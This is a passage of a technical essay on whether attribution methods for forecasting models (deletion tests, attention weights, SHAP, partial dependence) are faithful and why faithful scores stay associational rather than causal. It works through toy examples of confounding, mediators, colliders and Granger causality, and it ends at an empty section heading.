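The problem with f₃ arises in any test that changes one input but not related ones, because the resulting combination can be impossible, like the weeks that independent sampling creates for SHAP. Training constrains a model only where there are data, so its output for such inputs can be almost arbitrary. A large change in the forecast after a deletion may therefore show how the model reacts to an impossible input and reveal little about how it made the original forecast.

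Zhao and colleagues found that the values used to replace deleted inputs can change which attribution method performs better. They ranked individual cells, each one variable at one time step, by several methods and deleted them in steps of 10%. Three datasets, three types of model and three training runs gave 27 comparisons. When they replaced deleted cells with the variable's average, their Shapley ranking outperformed PAX-TS, which scores each cell by the effect of small local changes, in 24 of the 27. When they instead used the values a statistical model expected given the remaining cells, the same ranking outperformed PAX-TS in only 3. Against rankings based on removing one cell at a time, the number fell from 26 to 11.

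On one dataset, the replacement model's estimates were worse than plain averages for 22 of 72 sets of deleted cells. Leaving that dataset out did not restore the original result, as the Shapley ranking still beat one-at-a-time removal in only 5 of the remaining 18 runs. The median deletion score of the Shapley ranking also dropped from 0.93 to 0.10. This is probably because estimates based on neighbouring cells restore much of the deleted information, so the forecast barely changes. Replacing a cell with an average mainly tests whether the model uses that cell, while replacing it with an estimate from its neighbours tests whether it adds information beyond theirs.

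One alternative is to build data in which the right answer is known. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents software that adds a distinctive pattern to a noisy series, records its location, and checks whether attributions concentrate there. Baer notes that results from perturbation tests depend on implementation choices and differ systematically between classes of series. However, a model trained on synthetic data may learn to use an accidental by-product of how the data were generated instead of the planted pattern. A faithful attribution would then point away from the planted pattern and score poorly.

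Hertel and colleagues took another approach, hiding groups of inputs during training so that masked inputs would be familiar to the model. On the German grid data, their model's typical error was only 3 megawatts higher than the ordinary transformer's. But its explanations describe the new model, not the ordinary transformer. The new model relied mostly on past load, whereas two sampling-based SHAP methods indicated that the ordinary transformer relied more on the hour and the day of the week. The difference could come from the models, the explanation methods or both.

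*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) uses two models with the same architecture. The first is trained normally and supplies the attribution scores. The second is trained with 5% of each user's history masked at random, and it makes the predictions when the researchers mask 5% of the history at a time. This keeps the test inputs realistic, but it checks one model's scores against another model's behaviour. Separately trained models can rely on different inputs, so a poor result does not prove that the scores misdescribe the model they came from.

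### Attention weights and selection weights

The dispute over attention as explanation began in language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested models that classify texts or answer questions. In models with a recurrent layer before the attention layer, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The range rose to 0.48 to 0.84 in models that passed each word to the attention layer separately. For one negative film review, they found a very different set of weights that left the prediction unchanged.

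Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights by hand for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. They added that another possible explanation does not make the original one wrong. In their own experiments, they first set all weights equal. This barely changed accuracy on two news datasets, and they concluded that attention cannot be an explanation where the model does not need it.

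They then gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital discharge notes, its score was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.75 with the learned weights, and 0.50 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but this does not show that they describe how the original model reached its prediction. Much of the disagreement was about whether an explanation has to describe that process or only identify which words matter.

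Both sides' experiments are relevant to forecasting. The Temporal Fusion Transformer runs a recurrent layer before its attention layer, the arrangement in which Jain and Wallace found weak agreement between attention weights and other importance measures. Some forecasting models also seem not to depend on their attention weights. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding noise to a trained forecasting transformer's attention weights, or replacing them with a plain average, caused no noticeable loss of performance.

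In other forecasters, the attention weights do affect the predictions. *CVTA* (2026), which covers a model for irregularly timed series, reports that setting the attention weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest caused a substantial and consistent loss of accuracy. This test does not measure any influence a variable has through other routes. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026), on influenza forecasting, sets out a stricter protocol that masks the most attended weeks, the least attended weeks and a random selection of weeks, and compares the resulting errors.

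*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) makes a similar comparison on MOMENT, a pretrained forecasting model. It replaces the highest-scored past steps with the dataset average. A forecast step passes if the resulting change is large enough and clearly exceeds the change from replacing random or low-scored steps. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps that passed.

| Data | Random scores | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP |
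|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer data | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 |
| Influenza | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 |

"Transformer data" here means measurements from electricity transformers. Attention did worse than random scores on two of the four datasets. On a related measure, replacing the steps with the least attention changed the forecast more than replacing those with the most on three of the four datasets. The replacements were averages, so the inputs may have been unrealistic, but that objection applies to all four kinds of score.

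Pandey and colleagues benchmarked attribution methods on recommendation models, which predict what a user will do next from past interactions. They divided each history into groups by attribution score, masked one group at a time, and correlated the groups' scores with the predicted probability after masking. A faithful method should come close to −1, because masking important interactions should lower the probability. For a plain transformer that predicted whether a user would keep watching a video, tracing attention through the layers gave +0.93, meaning that masking the interactions with the most attention reduced the prediction least. On film ratings, the same method and type of model gave −0.95. Integrated gradients on a convolutional network gave −0.97 and −0.95 on the two tasks. Multiplying attention by gradients improved the transformer's video result to −0.83, but the correlation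 weakened to −0.31 when histories grew from 100 to 1,000 interactions.

An attention chart can also be consistent and respond to the input data without explaining the forecast. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) examines a model that forecasts Panama's electricity demand by applying attention to weather and calendar data for the 24 hours ahead. Over 31 days, the forecast peak had a median timing error of 0 hours, but the hour with the most attention was a median of 5 hours from the true peak and never matched it. Yet the attention pattern was similar from day to day and flattened when averages replaced the weather data. The result rules out reading the chart as the reason for the peak's timing. It does not show that the attention is useless, because a single set of weights serves all 24 forecasts, and the weather at one hour may affect demand at another.

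Tests of variable selection weights are rarer. Hertel and colleagues generated artificial load data from known rules, applied SHAP to those rules to obtain reference importances, and trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on the data. The model's weights for past inputs did not resemble the reference importances, nor did its weights for future inputs or any linear combination of the two. The model also assigned some weight to two inputs that were pure noise, though small weights on noise are unavoidable because a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

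However, the reference describes the rules behind the data, and a model can forecast well without using them. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was as accurate on these data as an ordinary transformer, and it may have inferred the daily pattern from past load rather than from the hour of day, as in the reference. To tell whether its weights are misleading or it uses an unexpected strategy, the researchers would have to mask inputs of the Temporal Fusion Transformer itself and compare the changes in its forecasts with its weights.

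## Why an attribution that is true of the model remains associational

An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness and still mislead a manager who wants to know what a price change would do. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Training on recorded data moves the model towards E[Y | X] or another summary of the same conditional distribution.
2. A faithful attribution describes the function that the model learned.
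3. E[Y | X = x] generally differs from E[Y | do(X = x)] unless the analysis blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

A back-door path is a route through the causal diagram from the treatment to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, such as price ← expected demand → sales. If this path is open, a faithful attribution describes a function that mixes the effect of price on sales with the association due to expected demand. Reading the score as an effect requires knowing that all back-door paths are closed, and that knowledge comes from outside the model.

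Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye point out in *Null importance* (2026) that the gap between association and causation also affects inputs that seem unimportant. If a model trained on squared error does equally well without an input, the average outcome does not depend on that input once the others are known, but changing the input could still change the outcome.

### Two shops with the same records

Take a shop near a stadium that charges more for crackers when it expects a crowd. Let X be the price and Y the sales, both measured from their averages, with price in steps of 10 cents and sales in tens of packets. Let Z be the demand that the manager expects but never writes down. The shop works as follows:

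X = Z + u

Y = −X + 3Z + e

Z, u and e are independent standard normal variables, and each week is independent of the others. At any given level of demand, the shop sells ten fewer packets if it raises the price by 10 cents, so the effect of price is −1.

A forecaster that receives only the price can use it as a clue to demand. The price is the sum of Z and u, which vary equally, so on average half of any deviation in price comes from demand, and E[Z | X] = X/2. Substituting this into the equation for sales gives

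E[Y | X] = −X + 3(X/2) = 0.5X

With unlimited data and perfect training, the forecaster therefore becomes f(x) = 0.5x, with a gradient of 0.5. Occlusion, integrated gradients and SHAP all give a score of 0.5x if the analyst uses the average price as the reference. In a week when the price is 20 cents above average, the price's score is +1, or ten packets, under each method. This score is faithful to the model, because the forecast is ten packets higher than it would be at the average price. But if the manager raised the price by 20 cents because of this score, the shop would sell 20 packets fewer.

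Now take a second shop, which sells gift boxes that customers judge partly by price. It sets prices without regard to demand, and those prices have variance 2. Its sales follow Y = 0.5X + e′, where e′ has variance 5.5.

| | Stadium shop | Gift shop |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of price | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of sales | 6 | 6 |
| Covariance of price and sales | 1 | 1 |
| Best forecast from price | 0.5x | 0.5x |
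| Attribution when the price is 2 steps above average | +1 | +1 |
| Effect of raising the price by one step | −1 | +0.5 |

For normal variables with mean zero, the variances and the covariance determine the joint distribution, so no statistical test on the records of price and sales could tell the shops apart, however many weeks they covered. The two forecasters would be the same function. Since an attribution method uses only the model and the data, every method would return the same scores for both shops. If read as effects, those scores would be right for the gift shop and have the wrong sign for the stadium shop.

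An experiment would distinguish the two shops. If both managers set their prices by lottery for a while, the slope in the stadium shop's records would change to −1 and the gift shop's would stay at +0.5. Raskutti and colleagues prove a related result: when the treatment is randomised, and consistency and positivity hold, the treatment has no association with the outcome if and only if it has no effect. A model trained on the lottery weeks would learn the effect of price, so a faithful attribution would describe that effect.

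The two shops are an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Part of the theorem is that for any system of causal mechanisms, there is another that produces the same observational data but has different effects. In one of their examples, patients who took a drug were 43 percentage points more likely to survive than those who did not, yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. In another, treatment and recovery are statistically independent. The records would be the same whether the treatment did nothing or treating everyone raised recovery from 50% to 75%, so a score of zero does not prove that an input has no effect.

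Bareinboim and colleagues also say that the theorem does not rule out causal inference from observational data if the analyst adds assumptions, often as a causal diagram.

### Scores that mislead without a hidden confounder

A faithful score can differ from an effect even without a hidden confounder. In each of the following cases, the records may contain every variable that matters.

**Mediators.** Suppose a promotion on Monday brings 200 extra people into the shop on Tuesday, and one in ten buys a packet of crackers. The promotion adds 20 packets to sales. A model that forecasts the week's sales on Tuesday evening from both the promotion and the number of visitors needs only the number of visitors. An attribution of zero to the promotion can therefore be true of the model, although cancelling the promotion would have reduced sales by 20 packets. Raskutti and colleagues describe this structure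 as a chain X → M → Y, in which X is irrelevant to prediction once M is known but still causes Y.

A mediator can also mislead when nobody records it. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe how Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospital policy was to admit these patients directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The prediction was correct under that policy, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthma patients home would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

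When two inputs carry the same information, an attribution can be faithful to the model and still give the real cause too little credit. Suppose sales records contain both the shelf price and the till price, which always agree, and customers respond to the shelf price. Two otherwise identical models, one using only the till price and the other the average of the two, will make the same forecasts for every week on record. A faithful attribution gives the shelf price a score of zero in the first model and half of the credit for price in the second. When two inputs are only closely correlated, how the credit is split between them can depend on accidents of training.

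**Proxies.** Give the stadium shop's forecaster last week's price X′ and sales Y′ as well, and suppose that demand, instead of changing every week, was the same in both weeks. The best forecast becomes

−0.75X + X′ + 0.75Y′

Last week's price now has the largest coefficient, but in this shop it has no effect on this week's sales. It improves the forecast because a high price last week, like high sales, is evidence of high demand.

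**Suppressors.** An input can also receive a score because it helps the model interpret another input. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes has a prevalence of 15% and is unrelated to breakfast. Working through these numbers, a reading of 130 after 20 grams of carbohydrate implies a 99% probability of diabetes, while the same reading after 100 grams implies a probability below 0.1%, because the breakfast already explains it. An accurate model must therefore lower its estimate when the breakfast was large, and the Shapley values for carbohydrate are negative. Nobody would conclude that a large breakfast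 protects against diabetes, but only because people know more about breakfast than the data contain.

The mechanism is collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, here the glucose reading, and holding it fixed makes its causes associated even when they are otherwise unrelated. The same bias occurs in sales forecasts. If a passing school party bought 60 packets last week, a good model will subtract them from last week's sales before projecting forward. The bulk order therefore gets a negative score, although it has no effect on next week's sales.

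A suppressor can also reverse the sign of a real risk factor's attribution. In a second simulated example, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. In this simulation, a higher index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but it also raises the blood measurements directly. The index's Shapley values are negative because, among patients with equal blood sugar, a high index is an alternative to diabetes as an explanation for the reading.

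**Effects of the target.** Glucose has a large positive score in the breakfast example, although it is a consequence of diabetes and giving someone sugar for a day would not make them diabetic. Zhao and Hastie illustrate the same error with a teacher who estimates how long students studied from their grades. Suppose each hour of study adds 5 points, study time has a standard deviation of 2 hours, and other influences on grades have a combined standard deviation of 10 points. Regressing hours on grades then gives a slope of 0.1, so a student with ten more points probably studied an hour longer. But adding ten points to a student's grade would not change how long they had studied.

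### Adding more inputs

A natural reply is to give the model more variables until no confounder is left out. Whether this works depends on which variables they are. For a set of variables C and the effect of X on Y, Pearl's back-door criterion requires that

- no variable in C is a direct or indirect effect of X; and
- C blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there. It also blocks a path that runs through a collider if the set contains neither the collider nor any of the collider's effects. A confounder on a path therefore has to go into the set, and a collider should usually stay out.

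Sometimes one variable plays both roles. Zhao and Hastie give an abstract diagram of this kind, which a shop might fill in as follows. When stock is high, the manager cuts the price to clear it, and the large display also sells more crackers, so stock is a confounder. Stock itself has two further causes. One is a supplier's special offer, which also leads the manager to lower the price, and the other is a local festival, which also raises sales. Adjusting for stock blocks the path price ← stock → sales but opens another:

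price ← offer → stock ← festival → sales

Among weeks with equally high stock, those without a supplier's offer are more likely to be festival weeks, and they also have higher prices. High prices therefore appear better for sales than they are. Adding either the offer or the festival to the adjustment set closes the path. Adding a mediator, such as the number of visitors, would break the rule against adjusting for effects of the treatment.

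Many forecasters use the target's own history in place of the missing confounder. In the stadium shop, adding one earlier week with the same demand moved the coefficient on price from +0.5 to −0.75. Adding four such weeks would move it to −0.93, close to the true effect of −1. But if demand in each week is unrelated to demand in the week before, as in the original example, the coefficient stays at +0.5 however much history the model uses. How close the coefficient gets to the true effect depends on how much information the history contains about demand, which the model's attributions do not measure.

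### One model, several effects

Suppose the manager does record expected demand. A model given both inputs learns −X + 3Z, and its coefficient on price is the correct effect, −1. Its coefficient on demand, 3, is the effect of demand with the price held fixed. The total effect of one more unit of demand is 2, because the manager also raises the price by one step, which lowers sales by 1.

Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in an adjusted model as a causal effect, because medical papers often list these coefficients in their second table. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the term in 2013. Every coefficient in the table has the same adjustment set, but a variable that is a confounder for one may be a mediator or a collider for another. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*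 describes the usual case, in which a confounder's coefficient is conditional on the treatment, which is by definition one of the confounder's effects. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

An analyst may choose a forecasting model's inputs so that the importance score for price has a causal interpretation, but that choice doesn't give the other variables' scores one. A variable importance chart can hide this difference because it shows price, demand, holidays and promotions on one axis, as if their scores could all be interpreted in the same way.

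### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

One common summary of a model does match a formula from causal inference. To draw a partial dependence plot for price, the analyst takes every recorded week, replaces its price with a chosen value x, runs the model and averages the forecasts, then repeats this for other values of x. If g is the model and C stands for all the other inputs, the plot shows

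PD(x) = E_C[g(x, C)]

Back-door adjustment computes the effect of setting the price to x as

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_C[E[Y | X = x, C]]

Zhao and Hastie point out that the partial dependence function is the same expression as the back-door adjustment formula if g equals the conditional expectation and C satisfies the back-door criterion. For the stadium shop with demand recorded, the model is −x + 3z and demand averages zero, so the plot is the line −x, with slope −1. With demand left out, the model is 0.5x and the slope is +0.5. The analyst follows the same procedure in both cases, and the plot does not show which case applies.

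Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the causal structure to justify the back-door condition, and a suitable plot. They apply this approach to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. To read the plots causally, they assume that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded variables, such as crime or distance to the centre, and that those variables block all back-door paths. The plots suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder missing from the data. They recommend using such plots to generate hypotheses for more careful study.

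A correct partial dependence plot can show a different effect from the one a reader has in mind. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that these plots show natural direct effects on the model's output, meaning the effect of changing one input while the others keep the values they had. For demand in the stadium shop, the plot has slope 3 because the price is held fixed. A total dependence plot, which lets the other inputs change in response, would have slope 2, but drawing it requires a causal model of how demand affects price.

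In Zhao and Hastie's data on cars, Japanese cars of the 1970s and early 1980s used much less fuel than American ones. The average engine displacement of the American cars was more than twice that of the Japanese cars, and the difference in fuel use became much smaller when the model held displacement and the other recorded features fixed. A buyer choosing between typical cars wants the total difference, while an engineer comparing how efficiently the manufacturers use fuel might want the smaller, direct one.

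### Causal versions of Shapley values

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the scores themselves. Ordinary Shapley values ask what the model is expected to forecast when only some inputs are known. Causal Shapley values, which Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, ask instead what it is expected to forecast after an intervention on those inputs:

V(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

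Computing this requires knowing how the other inputs respond to the intervention, so the analyst must supply a causal diagram. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, object that the complete diagram is seldom available. They instead use an algorithm that infers a diagram from the data by testing which variables are independent of each other. The attribution then depends on the algorithm's assumptions rather than the analyst's. For the two shops, where only price and sales are recorded, such tests would show that price and sales are related, but not why.

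The formula also contains f, the model, where a manager would want Y, the sales. In the stadium shop, intervening on price changes the forecast by 0.5 per step, so the causal Shapley value of price is still 0.5x, even if the analyst has drawn the correct diagram, including hidden demand. The score correctly describes how an intervention would change the forecast, not how it would change sales. Martin and Haufe report a related failure in the breakfast example, where causal Shapley values still assign carbohydrate a spurious negative score.

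Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, replaces the forecast with the outcome, observes the input it scores and intervenes on the others. Carbohydrate then gets a score of zero, and body mass index recovers its positive sign. The method removes collider bias but not confounding. It would still give price a score of +0.5 per step in the stadium shop, because it observes price rather than intervening on it. Martin and Haufe also assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the causal diagram is known.

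### Choosing variables to predict and to adjust

Forecasters often use an algorithm to select inputs. The lasso, for example, is a regression that penalises large coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. Raskutti and colleagues note that under standard conditions it keeps the variables that carry predictive information the others don't. But an analyst estimating a causal effect needs the variables that block back-door paths, and some of these add almost nothing to a forecast.

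Imagine that the shop's price closely follows the number of tourists in town, W. Let W have variance 1, let the price be W plus noise with variance 0.04, and let sales be

Y = −X + 0.5W + e

where e has variance 1. Once the model has the price, it knows W almost exactly. Dropping W raises the variance of the forecast error from 1.00 to about 1.01, so an algorithm that selects for prediction may well discard it. But the coefficient on price then changes from −1 to −0.52. The forecast is about 1% worse and the estimated effect is wrong by nearly half.

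The economists Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen proposed a remedy in 2014, known as double selection. For the shop, the procedure would be:

1. Use the lasso to select the variables that predict sales, leaving price out.
2. Use the lasso again to select the variables that predict price.
3. Regress sales on price together with every variable selected in either step.

Tourist numbers explain 96% of the variation in price, so the second step keeps them. This step matters because the bias from omitting a variable is roughly the product of its association with the treatment (price) and its association with the outcome (sales). If both steps drop a variable, both associations are weak and the bias is small. A single selection based on sales can drop a variable that is weakly associated with sales but strongly associated with price, and the resulting bias can be serious.

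Double selection still chooses only from the variables that the analyst offers it, so it cannot adjust for unrecorded demand. It can also select variables that do not belong in the final regression. The second step would probably select the number of visitors, for example, which is a mediator. The analyst therefore has to exclude effects of the treatment beforehand. A low variable selection weight in a forecasting model is also not a good reason to leave a variable out of an adjustment set.

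### Causal wording in applied papers

Researchers regularly skip these steps when they use attributions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list three kinds of claim found in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They say that no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong additional assumptions.

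That verdict seems too strict for the claim that a feature caused a prediction, which a data scientist can test on the model itself. The claim that an attribution score gives the effect of raising a feature by one unit is also about the model, but it is usually false. In the earlier linear model of cracker sales, a price 0.50 below average had a SHAP score of +20 packets, but raising the price by 1.00 lowers the forecast by 40. Unlike these two claims, a claim about the underlying phenomenon needs what Sarpong and Commey call "a separate, explicit causal model".

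They also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. Its items include the baseline, how the method represents a missing feature, and the known failure modes in the researchers' setting. This information would let a reader reproduce a score and understand what it means for the model. The checklist does not include a causal diagram, so a reader of a paper that completes it could still be unable to judge whether a score for price is any evidence of how customers would respond to a price change.

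## Whether time order makes the claim causal

Forecasting models seem to avoid some of these problems because their inputs come before the target. An effect cannot precede its cause, so a reader may conclude that a past input with a high attribution must be a cause of what followed. The economist Clive Granger based a definition of causality for time series on the same idea. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* quotes his 1980 statement that "The arrow of time imposes the structure necessary".

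A model that uses only past inputs will not usually mistake an effect of the target for a cause, as the teacher did when estimating study time from grades, because next week's sales cannot have caused last week's price. But an earlier series can predict a later one because something else influences both, or by chance. Chance is a serious risk for series that drift. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, describe a 1926 finding by the statistician Udny Yule about pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A test that should find a false relation 5% of the time found one more than 70% of the time.

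### One rainfall and two rivers

Suppose the same rain falls on the hills above two separate rivers. It reaches a gauge on the short river after one day and a gauge on the long river after two. Let Z be the day's rainfall, X the level of the short river and Y the level of the long river, all measured from their averages:

X_t = Z_{t−1} + u_t

Y_t = Z_{t−2} + e_t

Z, u and e are independent standard normal variables, unrelated from one day to the next.

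Yesterday's level of the short river, X_{t−1} = Z_{t−2} + u_{t−1}, reflects the same rainfall as today's level of the long river, Y_t. Each level has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5 and X_{t−1} explains a quarter of the variance of Y_t. The best forecast is 0.5X_{t−1}, and no other past value of X or Y improves it. A forecasting model trained on both gauges would rely entirely on yesterday's level of the short river, and a faithful temporal attribution would show this, even though damming the short river would not change the long one.

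A longer record from the two gauges would not reveal the mistake. Imagine another valley in which the short river does flow into the long one, with

Y_t = 0.5X_{t−1} + e′_t

where X again has variance 2 and e′ has variance 1.5. All the means, variances and covariances are the same as before, so the records of the two valleys are statistically identical, like those of the two shops.

Measuring the rainfall would distinguish them. If the rivers are separate and Z_{t−2} is known, the forecast error has variance 1 with or without X. A poor rain gauge would help only a little. If its readings have error variance 1, a forecast from them alone has error variance 1.5. Adding the short river reduces this to 1.33, so the short river would still appear to matter.

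### What Granger causality claims

The definition that Granger (1969) proposed, and later generalised, takes account of such third variables. Let Ω_t be all the information in the universe up to time t, and let Ω_t − X_{≤t} be the same information without the past and present of X. Then X Granger-causes Y if, for some set of values A,

P(Y_{t+1} ∈ A | Ω_t) ≠ P(Y_{t+1} ∈ A | Ω_t − X_{≤t})

By this definition, the short river does not Granger-cause the long one, because Ω_t includes the rainfall. But nobody has Ω_t, so Granger's *Testing for Causality* (2010), a reprint of a 1980 paper, starts with a general definition and narrows it to one that researchers can apply.

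Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, state the usable version as two conditions. The past of X must reduce the variance of the forecast error:

Var(Y_{t+1} | X_{≤t}, Y_{≤t}) < Var(Y_{t+1} | Y_{≤t})

The inequality must also hold after adding the past of every other available series to both sides. In the classic test, the analyst fits one regression of Y on its own past and another that also includes the past of X, then uses an F-test to check whether the second fits better. For the two rivers, the error variance is 2 without the past of X and 1.5 with it, so with enough data the analyst would conclude that X Granger-causes Y. Including the rainfall reverses the result. Hendry and Teräsvirta note that adding variables can reverse a conclusion about Granger causality in either direction. They also report that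 Granger meant the test to compare out-of-sample forecasts and was disappointed that researchers mostly ran it on the data used to fit the models.

Granger himself became cautious about the word "causal". In 1977 he suggested "temporally related" as a better description, and in his Nobel lecture he remarked that "many ridiculous papers appeared". Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, by the economist Kevin Hoover, describes the case that made the limits of Granger causality clear. In 1972 Christopher Sims showed that the money supply Granger-causes US nominal GNP, which seemed to support the monetarist view of business cycles. In the debate that followed, economists concluded that the money supply helped predict GNP, but that this did not imply the Federal Reserve could steer the economy by changing the money supply.

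Granger causality can also miss a real cause. Butler and colleagues give a system without noise in which X drives Y:

X_t = 3.9X_{t−1} − 3.9X²_{t−1}

Y_t = 3.7Y_{t−1} − 3.7Y²_{t−1} − 0.74X_{t−1}Y_{t−1}

Solving the second equation for X_{t−1} requires only two successive values of Y. The past of Y therefore contains everything that X could add to a forecast. As a result, X does not Granger-cause Y, although changing X would change Y.

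### Anticipation and coarse sampling

People act on what they expect, which can reverse the order of cause and effect in the records. Suppose the shop announces on Monday that crackers will cost more from Friday, and customers stock up on Wednesday. If the records contain only sales and the prices charged, high sales come two days before the price rise and help to predict it. A Granger test would suggest that sales drive the price, although customers bought early because of the coming price rise. Recording the announcement would put the cause before the effect.

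Preparations for an expected event can also look like its causes, as with the staff rota that predicted busy weeks. Money could predict GNP in the same way if a central bank expanded the money supply whenever it expected growth.

The time order visible in data also depends on how often the data are recorded. Suppose a loudspeaker promotion X raises sales Y an hour later, so that Y_t = X_{t−1} + e_t, with X and e independent from hour to hour and both of variance 1. In hourly records, the promotion explains half of the variance of sales. If the shop records data only every second hour, the promotion that affected each recorded sales figure is missing, and the explained share falls to zero. Daily totals keep the association, but they place cause and effect on the same day, so the records no longer show which came first.

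Butler and colleagues note that slightly coarser sampling can help by smoothing out noise, but that sampling too coarsely makes a delayed link look simultaneous. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) reports that one version of Granger causality survives coarser sampling. But that version also counts simultaneous association, so it generally cannot determine the direction of influence.

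### Reading a causal graph out of a forecaster

Several methods use a trained forecaster in place of the regression test. *UnCLe* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers train neural networks to predict the series and then infer the causal links from the trained networks. In a common design, each series i has its own network:

x̂_{t,i} = W₂ σ(W₁ x_{t−k:t−1} + b₁) + b₂

Here x_{t−k:t−1} holds the last k values of every series and σ is a nonlinear function. Series j can influence this forecast only through the weights in W₁ that multiply its past values. Training therefore adds a penalty on the size of each series' group of weights, which pushes groups that do not help the forecast towards zero. If the group for series j is zero, the forecast cannot depend on j, and the method returns no link from j to i.

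*Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) describes estimating links from input-layer weights in this way. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) uses the gradient of the forecast with respect to each past input and treats a large gradient as a sign of a causal link. That gradient is an ordinary attribution score, so the method infers a link between variables from a score that describes the forecaster.

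Attention-based discovery takes a similar step. The best-known example, the Temporal Causal Discovery Framework (TCDF) of 2019, keeps the candidate series with high attention weights, then checks that shuffling their values worsens the forecast. Fesanghary and Havaldar (2026), in *GRACE*, object that the softmax makes the candidates compete for weight and that users have to tune the cutoff for a link on each dataset.

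For the two rivers, any of these methods, working correctly, would report an arrow from the short river to the long one. Better training would not remove the arrow, because the link improves the forecast. *Causal Local States* (2026) notes more generally that a link due to a hidden confounder is spurious but can still improve predictions, so the best set of links for forecasting need not be the causal one.

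### Conditional independence tests

Another family of methods starts from every possible link between past and present and removes those that the data do not support. The most prominent is PCMCI, which works in two stages.

1. For each series, it assembles a set B of past values that might be direct causes. It drops a candidate if the candidate and the series are independent once stronger candidates are taken into account.
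2. It keeps the link from X_{t−τ} to Y_t only if the two are still dependent given the other candidates for Y_t and the candidates for X_{t−τ} itself, that is, given B(Y_t) without X_{t−τ} and B(X_{t−τ}).

Conditioning on the causes of the cause matters because most series resemble their own recent past, which can make unrelated series look linked. PCMCI also uses fewer conditioning variables than a Granger test that includes the whole past of every series, so it can detect weaker links in a short record.

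If the records include rainfall, PCMCI should remove the false link between the rivers, because X_{t−1} and Y_t are independent given Z_{t−2}. Without rainfall it keeps the link, as a Granger test would. Its conclusions are causal only under assumptions that also matter for Granger methods:

| Assumption | What it requires | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause | The records include every variable that influences two of the series | Separate rivers appear to be linked |
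| Faithfulness of the distribution | Independence in the data means that the graph has no corresponding link, so effects never cancel exactly | A real link is missing |
| Correct lags | The window covers the slowest effect, and sampling is frequent enough for the fastest | A link disappears or loses its direction |
| Stable structure | The same links and lags hold throughout the record | The result mixes different periods |

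The second assumption, faithfulness, is unrelated to whether an attribution is faithful to its model. If the manager raises the price by exactly enough to cancel each expected rush, sales stay flat and are independent of the price even though customers respond to it, so a test would remove a real link. When faithfulness fails but all the other assumptions hold, a full Granger test can still be trusted if it finds a link, but not if it finds none. PCMCI can also find false links, because if its first stage drops a real cause, its second stage can't control for that cause.

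LPCMCI, an extension of PCMCI, allows for hidden common causes and can mark a link as due to one. Butler and colleagues caution that the mark does not identify the common cause, and that the method needs much more computation. With only the two gauges, LPCMCI would have to leave the nature of the link open, because the records fit both valleys. Most methods do not allow for hidden common causes. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions of eleven methods, including PCMCI and four based on deep learning, and none of them is designed for hidden common causes.

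### Tests on rivers with known structure

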